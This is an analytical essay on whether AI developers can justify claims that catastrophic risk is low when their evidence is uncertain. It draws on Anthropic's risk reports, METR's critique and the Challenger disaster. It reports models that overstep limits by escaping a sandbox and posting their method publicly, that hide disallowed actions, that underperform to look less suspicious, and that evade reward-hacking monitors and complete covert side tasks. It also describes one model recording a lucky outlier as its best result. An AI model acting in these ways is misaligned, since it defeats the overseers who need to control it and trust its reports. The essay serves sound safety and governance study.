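# Whether a conclusion that catastrophic risk is low can be justified when the evidence is admittedly uncertain

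## What a low-risk conclusion claims, and why the evidence for it has weakened

A low-risk conclusion is a developer's published claim that the chance of catastrophic harm from its AI system is low or very low. Developers make these claims in system cards, the long technical documents that accompany new models, and in separate risk reports. The claims matter because a company that judges the risk low will usually go on to use the model, sell it or train a stronger one. In 2023 and 2024 the evidence for them was fairly simple, because the models failed tests that a dangerous system would have passed. The best models now pass many of those tests, but developers still publish low-risk conclusions, based on evidence they themselves describe as uncertain.

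### The Mythos Preview conclusion

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of partners, for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said this restriction did not follow from its policy on catastrophic risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that overall "catastrophic risks remain low", but conceded in the same passage that reaching this conclusion had taken judgement calls. These were needed because the model saturates many of Anthropic's most concrete and objectively scored tests, which means it scores at or near the top and the tests no longer separate safe ability from dangerous ability. Anthropic rated the remaining evidence poorly. It described trends in performance as "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from staff who used the model as subjective and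 not necessarily reliable.

The word "low" summarises four separate findings, each with its own qualifier.

| Risk | Anthropic's finding | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Production of known chemical or biological weapons | Very low | "but not negligible" |
| Production of novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, even if the model went on general release | "with substantial uncertainty" |
| Misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions | Very low | Higher than for previous models |
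| Automated research and development | The model does not cross the threshold | Less confidence than for any prior model |

These findings rest on different grounds. For known weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had the dangerous ability, and its "very low" risk rating depends on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous exchanges. For novel weapons, it argued that the model lacks the ability. The finding on automated research is that the model cannot yet compress two years of AI progress into one, which is a claim about ability rather than a level of risk.

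Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it made the four findings, the term covers the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory purposes, its definition is much wider and includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. A cyberattack that did two billion dollars of damage would meet the regulatory definition but would be unlikely to meet the policy's. A finding that catastrophic risk is low in the policy's sense therefore does not show that a smaller disaster is unlikely.

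Anthropic reported that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, had seemed to hide them. Late in its evaluation, the company also discovered oversights in its assessment process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and relying too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning. "We are not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines," it wrote. The evidence may therefore have gaps that nobody has found, in addition to known ones such as saturation.

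### From ruling out a threshold to judging the whole

Anthropic's earlier policies required a narrower judgment than an overall verdict. They used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards under a developer's policy. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing was meant to produce a rule-out, meaning evidence strong enough to show that a model is below the threshold.

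A rule-out tests for a prerequisite of the ability in question. Suppose that any model able to do an AI researcher's job must also be able to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at those tasks then can't do the job, and the developer can stop there. Version 2.2 used these tasks as the checkpoint for its two thresholds on AI research. If a model succeeds at the tasks, it may or may not be able to do the researcher's job, so the developer has to look for other evidence.

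The written standard of proof was demanding. Anthropic had to map the plausible routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills, and to forecast informally how further training might change the results. If it could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic was similarly cautious in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards before determining whether the model needed them.

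The Mythos Preview card describes how this method stopped working for AI research. Anthropic had used a suite of automated research tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. On every task, the new model passed the score that Anthropic equated with eight hours of skilled human work. On one task, which involves speeding up low-level code, it achieved a speedup of about 399 times, above the 300 that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of work. It missed the 40-hour mark on a compiler-writing task, scoring 77 per cent against a required 90. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the suite no longer gives any evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, and did not use the results in its determination.

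On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said of Claude Opus 4.6 that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy. In explaining the new version, 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds, with biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies end.

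Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) still requires the company to state whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it shifts the emphasis to Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months to assess the overall level of risk after safeguards and explain its reasoning. Instead of listing fixed safeguards for future models, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone. The change was already under way in October 2024, when Version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

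A reasonable defence of the move is that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because the declaration would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report this as Anthropic's view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. After a rather negative first reaction, they ended up fairly positive about the new version, but they object that it still relies largely on self-reporting. That objection also weakens the defence, because a company that dislikes declaring a threshold crossed has much the same interest in judging overall risk to be low, and outsiders have fewer fixed points against which to check an overall judgement.

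### What remains when the tests are saturated

Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on its own experience of the model at work. The official responsible for the policy talked to employees, observed their research, and judged that the model was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic believes this judgement was informed, but acknowledges that its basis is hard to show to anyone else. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold those conversations this time.

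Taken alone, the trend evidence points towards the danger. Anthropic combined scores from many benchmarks into a single index and found that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts split the timeline. Based on interviews with the people involved, the company attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. It said the interviews were both its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

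The evidence is better for novel biological weapons, where models can still fail some of the tests. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help on a scale of 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and the graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. Both studies rely on small samples and expert opinion, but unlike a saturated test, they could have produced a different result for a more dangerous model.

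The rating for misaligned models has a different problem, because it depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test has the same test record as one that behaves well everywhere. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could always make the case against sabotage, because the technology may increasingly have "the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

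### Safety cases

A "strong argument" requires the kind of document that other industries call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Test results alone do not qualify, because the developer also has to explain why they are enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so the system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

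The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it could not cause the harm even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. In 2024 the British government's AI safety institute, AISI, thought capability tests were enough for the severe risks it had in mind, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. It expected more capable models to need other kinds of argument. Once models saturate these tests, an inability argument loses its easiest support, but the biology trials show that it can still have other support.

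A developer writing a safety case must also define "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues defined unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Anthropic's four findings include no such figures, which makes it easy to use the risk labels inconsistently. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary had described the alignment risk as "low" while the body of the card described it as "very low".

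### An estimate and the confidence in it

Even a precise figure would not show how much evidence supports it. If one coin has landed heads on half of 10,000 tosses, and another coin of unknown make has never been tossed, a sensible person gives both a 50 per cent chance of heads. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the first barely changes. For the second, someone who began by thinking every possible bias equally likely should now put the chance of heads on the next toss at eleven in twelve, or about 92 per cent.

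The two coins began with the same estimate but very different support for it. Likewise, a risk estimate is a judgement of how probable the harm is, and confidence is how well supported that judgement is. "Low (with substantial uncertainty)" gives both. On automated research, Anthropic kept its earlier verdict and lowered only its confidence. Uncertainty about a low risk estimate is lopsided, because an estimate near zero has little room to fall, so new evidence that changes it a lot must raise it. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty.

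Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 1 per cent chance of danger is 1:99. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is present divided by its probability if the danger is absent. If a dangerous model would fail a test one time in ten and a harmless model would fail it every time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the odds of danger from 1:99 to 1:990. A top score on a saturated test is about equally probable from either model, so it has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds.

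There are three main positions on what a developer may publish when most of its likelihood ratios are near 1 or hard to estimate, which this arithmetic does not settle. The first is that a developer who has weighed everything it knows, including staff experience and material it cannot release, may conclude that the risk is low even though no single item proves it. The second is that the published argument must itself establish the claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not do this. The third is that a developer who cannot show that a model is safe should issue no verdict on the risk and should take the precautions that a dangerous model would require.

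## The view that a judgement over all the evidence is enough

A developer that holds this view judges risk by asking what it should believe given everything it knows. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this the requirement of total evidence, under which people who apply probability to a real situation must use all the evidence they have. Suppose a doctor knows that nine in ten people with an infection recover within a week, but that only one in ten do so if they have a damaged immune system. If the doctor knows that a patient has a damaged immune system, the doctor should put that patient's chance of recovering within a week at one in ten, because the nine-in-ten figure, though true of infected people overall, doesn't take the damaged immune system into account.

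Under the same rule, a developer may not judge a model on its test scores alone. Staff who have worked with a model for weeks know things about it that no benchmark measures, and the developer knows how it trained the model and how earlier models turned out. Some of this knowledge is subjective or confidential, but that is not a reason to leave it out.

No single piece of evidence has to be conclusive. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1:9, and runs three checks. A harmless model always passes each check and a dangerous model passes it a third of the time, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of one third. One pass lowers the chance of danger to about 3.6 per cent, and three passes lower it to about 0.4 per cent if the checks are independent.

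A company that declines to estimate the risk still has to choose whether to use the model, sell it or train the next one. In its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk low for each of its priority threats. It concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test, because the work kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Caution has drawbacks too. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, its partners could not have used it to find and fix flaws in important software. This is a good argument for making an estimate but a weaker one for publishing the estimate as a finding, because a company can act on its best guess and call it a guess.

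### The argument about automated research

Anthropic's determination on Mythos Preview and automated research applies this method to a case where the trend looked bad. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computing power.

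Under this definition, the trend alone could settle the question only if progress had not sped up, because AI could not then have been speeding it up. Progress had sped up, so Anthropic had to find out why. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

Two of them concern the past. One is the interview evidence that human researchers made the gains without significant help from AI, about which Anthropic told outside reviewers more than it published. The other is Anthropic's point that the trend measures the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI that contributed must have been an earlier model. That is correct, but it also means the trend can't show whether Mythos Preview itself will accelerate progress. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen what the model would contribute to its successors.

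The third reason is about productivity. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average, as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in output speeds up progress by about 30 per cent. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of how research effort turns into progress, which researchers can't get from using the model.

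Finally, Anthropic looked into early claims by staff that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. Sometimes, for example, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic conceded that it had followed up only positive claims, which biases the sample. Such a follow-up corrects exaggerated successes, but it can't find contributions that nobody noticed.

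Anthropic based its judgement mainly on everyday use of the model, and published examples of what its staff had seen. In one, a user twice asked the model to check the facts in a tutorial it had written, and still found errors afterwards. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how a piece of Anthropic's software behaves before the user asked it to run a simple test, which settled the question. In a third, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. Anthropic chose these examples because they were representative and easy to share. Its staff had worked on faults like these for months, so it doubted that better prompting would remove them.

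The results of an outside test were more mixed. The testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement the same insights. But they also found that the model judged poorly which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little, and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was unusually easy to check, which favours an AI system, but the model was also short of time, so its result is a lower limit on what it can do.

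This evidence gives much stronger support to the conclusion that Mythos Preview can't replace a senior scientist than to the conclusion that it won't dramatically speed up research. People who work with the model daily are well placed to see that it can't do a senior scientist's job if it keeps repeating measurements in the hope of a lucky result. But it might still speed up research dramatically through a few narrow skills. Anthropic thought this unlikely by default, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models, and it expected staff to notice any narrow skill strong enough to matter. Those are reasonable expectations about AI research in general, but they aren't based on observations of Mythos Preview.

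### The argument about misaligned models

Anthropic had already made a cumulative argument of this kind about misaligned models in February. Its report focused on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic claimed that models trained by its usual methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals, that its assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no sign of them, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from an assessment of that kind. Anthropic thought that none of these claims was enough alone, but judged from all three together that the chance that Opus 4.6 had such goals was very low. It considered its case weaker for context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a harmful aim only in certain rare situations.

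Each claim addresses a weakness in the other. An assessment that finds nothing wrong provides little reassurance if the model can hide its aims. Showing that the model can't hide them doesn't help much either unless someone checks what they are.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the Mythos Preview card, keeps this pattern but splits the risk into whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic considered six routes to harm, such as undermining safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, and copying the model out of the company's control.

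The argument begins with prior expectations. Earlier models had been widely used without showing signs of coherent harmful goals, and when Anthropic deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to its normal methods did not readily produce subtle misalignment. Anthropic gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

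Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview score each of its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how far the task might encourage a model to seek power or influence in the wider world. No task scored above 18. The scoring failed on 0.3 per cent of tasks, which staff reviewed by hand. Anthropic also tested a key part of the system that monitors training for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90 per cent of a set of realistic hacks often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to disguise hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. The model got none of them below the severe level with one attempt at each, but succeeded with about 40 per cent when given up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considered this second test unrealistically hard on the monitor, since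 it does not train its models to evade the monitor.

The argument about capability concerns only whether Mythos Preview could carry out the tasks on the six routes secretly and at the first attempt. Anthropic accepted that the model might be able to carry out every one of them if nobody monitored it and it could keep trying. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with about 0 per cent for earlier models. Anthropic called the new rate low in absolute terms but could not rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. In a separate test, the model once submitted a worse answer than it had available to look less suspicious.

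The last layer is monitoring inside the company. Anthropic believed that its automated review of past activity would probably find evidence of any egregious behaviour on most of the routes. It knew of gaps in coverage and ways to fool the monitors, but thought the model was unlikely to exploit them without knowing about them or having a chance to practise. Because the review happens after the event, it also cannot protect against irreversible harm.

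Anthropic listed 21 mitigating factors across the six routes and rated 11 as moderate, 10 as weak and none as strong. It concluded from these that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, by essentially every measure the company had. The risk was still higher because the model was more capable and Anthropic's staff let it work with less supervision.

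A conclusion of "very low" can follow from factors that are each weak or moderate, as the example of the three checks shows, but only to the extent that the factors are independent. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent, but several share the premise that Mythos Preview is not good at hiding things. The training checks work best if serious misalignment leaves visible signs. The alignment assessment would expose a coherent harmful goal, and the monitoring of internal use would catch harmful acts, because the model can't reliably keep secrets. The good record of earlier models is also weaker evidence if they could have hidden their goals.

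The example comes out differently if one dangerous model in three conceals itself well enough to pass all three checks and the other two fail all three. Each check still has a likelihood ratio of one third, but so do three passes together, so the chance of danger stays at 3.6 per cent instead of falling to 0.4. Anthropic's evidence probably lies between these extremes, since some misaligned behaviour would come to light without any failure of concealment. But the 3.8 per cent result matters more than its size suggests, because it affects nearly every part of the argument at once.

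### What carries over from earlier models

The two arguments mix observations of Mythos Preview with expectations that Anthropic formed elsewhere.

| Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Failures and successes in everyday research | Mythos Preview, including early versions |
| Training records and tests of concealment | Mythos Preview, including early versions |
| No sign of coherent harmful goals after wide use | Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models |
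| Difficulty of producing subtle misalignment on purpose | Experiments on models no stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Human researchers made the recent gains | Interviews about work done before Mythos Preview |
| How far extra output speeds up progress | A general estimate about research |

An expectation carried over from an earlier model is still evidence, but its value depends on how similar the two models are. In February, Anthropic wrote that this inference was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. It set three conditions for the earlier model. The company must have experience of deploying it and have trained it in a similar way to the new one, it must not be dramatically less capable than the new one, and it must have shown no significant warning signs while people were actively looking for them. Opus 4.6 met these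 conditions well because it was close to Opus 4.5 in both training and ability.

Inferring that a new model is low risk from an earlier model's rating is safest when the new model is no more capable than the earlier one. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits, so the earlier judgement supported the later one.

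Mythos Preview is the hard case because its large jump in ability strained the condition that the earlier model must not be dramatically less capable. It also saturated many of the tests that could have made up for the weaker inference. Anthropic responded by giving the inference from the earlier model less weight and relying more on direct observation, as the requirement of total evidence demands. But direct observation takes time, and the company has to make its first decisions about a model before it has observed much.

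Those first decisions did not go entirely well. Early signs of the model's strength worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. Early versions then took reckless actions that concerned the company. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic later conceded that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first used the model. Its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar behaviour, but the company could not tell how this would carry over to real work.

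No catastrophe followed, and Anthropic found no hidden goal behind the behaviour, which was mostly an overeager pursuit of assigned tasks. The episode therefore does not refute the later rating, but it shows that a review of the available evidence can miss an important trait when a model is much more capable than its predecessors.

Defenders can answer that the judgement has changed with the evidence. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk in August in response to recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which recast the case as eight claims, still includes experience with earlier models in the argument. It also lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

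Comparison with earlier assessments is still part of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model, which differ in their safeguards against misuse. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the alignment risk update in their system card as "a delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. Under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz is much harsher about the card's treatment of automated research.

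Comparing each model with the last is efficient and focuses attention on what is new, but small changes can add up. If each of ten models differs only slightly from the one before, no single comparison will show a large change, even though the tenth may have little in common with the first. A developer that reasons this way needs to rebuild the whole argument from time to time, as Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are meant to do.

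### Agreement from outside the system card

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, basically agreed with Anthropic's verdicts in an informal comment on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. He thought it very likely that the model was below the relevant thresholds for automated research, weapons and cyberattacks, but that someone with access only to the system card should be much less sure. His own confidence came largely from outside the card: from an assumption that Opus 4.5 was broadly continuous with earlier models and not a big increase in scale, from METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete, and from some assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests and its staff survey.

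Greenblatt objected that most of the card's cyberattack tests were saturated, and that Anthropic had neither stated a threshold for cyberattacks nor argued for its overall judgement. For the more serious of its two biological thresholds, he said, Anthropic relied mainly on a text-based trial in which the model came extremely close to the limit. For automated research, he said, it relied on a survey of employees, and the model would stay below the threshold if most of them thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

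A few months later, staff put the average productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, which would probably have failed the productivity criterion. By then Anthropic had replaced that criterion with the argument that even a fourfold gain falls well short of doubling the pace of progress. The new argument may be better. But someone making an overall judgement can keep the same conclusion after almost any single bad result, by giving the result less weight or explaining it differently, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the reinterpretation is sound or just convenient.

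Another commenter questioned one of Greenblatt's background assumptions, replying that Opus 4.5 had plausibly received much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than the previous Opus models. If so, it differed more from its predecessors than Greenblatt had assumed.

Defenders reply that all expert risk assessment works like this. An engineer who approves a bridge relies on what the profession has learned about steel and load from earlier bridges, rather than deriving it all again from tests on the new one. A doctor can't interpret a test result without some idea of how common the disease is. On this view, Greenblatt's comment supports the position, since a well-informed outsider used background knowledge and reached the same conclusion as Anthropic.

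The reply is right that nobody can do without background knowledge, and Carnap's rule would not allow anyone to ignore it. But how much that knowledge can support depends on how well it has been tested. Engineers have compared their expectations with a great many bridges, including some that collapsed. AI developers have only a few generations of models to learn from, and each new one may have abilities that no earlier one had. Greenblatt's agreement is only partly independent, because it rested partly on trust in work that Anthropic had done but not fully described.

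The requirement of total evidence also applies to the reader, who has different evidence. Anthropic's staff can draw on months of use, confidential research and the interviews behind the trend analysis. A reader has the system card and some general knowledge of the field, and knows that the company has an interest in the answer. Even if both follow the requirement perfectly, the company can be justified in believing that the risk is low while the reader is justified in remaining unsure.

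## The view that the published argument must establish the claim

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants would treat that reader's doubt as a fault in the document. Their approach, called safety assurance, requires anyone who claims that a system is safe to prove it to people who don't already believe it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases, uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety. Because those words apply to the argument rather than the system, a safe system can have a failed safety case.

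The reasoning behind a conclusion matters because people reuse it. A developer that reaches a true conclusion by a bad method will probably use the same method on its next model, and may reach the same conclusion about that model even if it is false.

### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

A burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows that managers at NASA and one of its contractors had reversed the usual burden of proof in a conference call the night before the launch.

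Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53 degrees (12°C), and on that flight soot had escaped past a seal. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees.

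The Thiokol engineers' evidence was thin. When NASA asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75 degrees, which suggested that cold might not be the cause. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour, overruled the engineers and returned to recommend launching. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

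Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, had presented the advice against launching and then changed his mind. He told the inquiry that his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but this time had tried to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The evidence was too weak to prove either that the seals would hold or that they would fail. The usual rule would therefore have stopped the launch, but Thiokol had slipped into requiring proof that the seals would fail, so the launch went ahead.

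In 1985, after inspectors found that a seal had failed on an earlier shuttle flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived the constraint six times in a row, and all six flights returned safely. The judgement that it was safe to fly was right each time, but the reasoning behind it was as poor on those flights as on the seventh, when Challenger was destroyed.

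A developer whose tests are saturated is in a similar position to Thiokol's engineers, because the results can't prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. The developer can publish a low-risk conclusion if critics have to prove danger, but it needs better evidence first if it has to prove safety.

### The survey behind Anthropic's conclusion

METR applied the second rule to the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher and so could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research was a good early proxy for other fields. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the evidence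 for the first claim was mainly a survey of 16 staff.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 respondents would have ticked that box if they thought the chance was 40 per cent, or if they thought it was one in a million. METR concluded that the answers were compatible with any risk between 0 and 50 per cent, which is far too wide a range to support a rating of "very low".

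Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three said that a replacement was likely within three months, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

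This was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) rated this a significant issue in the original version of its review. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 per cent, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one had not said.

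Following up only the worrying answers also biases the result. Some people who said "likely" may have misread the question, as may some who said "unlikely", but Anthropic's procedure could correct only the mistaken "likely" answers. METR thought staff might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

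The wording of the survey may have pushed in the same direction. Staff read in its opening line that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had also found in its own trials with software developers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "below 1 per cent" or a space for respondents to write in any percentage.

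Better answers would not have fixed the rest of the argument. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic had not argued for this. METR also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

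### What METR's scores measure

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It could accept the conclusion while rejecting the argument because it scores each major claim on three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, without leaving ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is. Agreement is whether METR considers the claim strongly supported by evidence from any source, including evidence the developer never mentioned.

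The updated version of the review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey, gives these scores for the main steps.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not scored | Uncertain |
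| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the last, but was uncertain about the step between them. So even if the conclusion is true, Anthropic's argument may not establish it.

In grading the rigour of Anthropic's report, METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but outside evidence had already persuaded it that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, METR said, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. The same flaw can therefore get a milder grade when the conclusion has support from elsewhere. This makes the absence of critical issues weak evidence that Anthropic's argument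 was good, and the flaws themselves are a better guide.

### Good reasons and the reasons actually used

Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. Suppose a juror has heard a reliable confession and seen matching fingerprints, but bases his belief that the defendant is guilty on the defendant's tattoos. The juror has good reasons to believe the defendant is guilty, which philosophers call propositional justification. But his belief isn't based on those reasons, so it lacks doxastic justification. Although his belief is true, the same reasoning would lead him to believe that an innocent defendant with the same tattoos was guilty.

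METR's split verdict has the same structure. There were good reasons to think that the risk was very low, but Anthropic's published argument did not rely on them. METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded largely by its own evaluations and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

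The verdict applies to the published argument, not to the beliefs of Anthropic's staff, who may have had good reasons that they left out of the report. Anthropic privately sent METR further material, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this material meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough without the outside evidence.

The cases also differ in timing. The juror had the confession and the fingerprints before reaching a verdict, but Anthropic published its conclusion in February, before most of the reassuring public record existed. That record exists only because Anthropic released the model. A safety case is supposed to justify a release in advance, so it can't rely on evidence that comes from the release.

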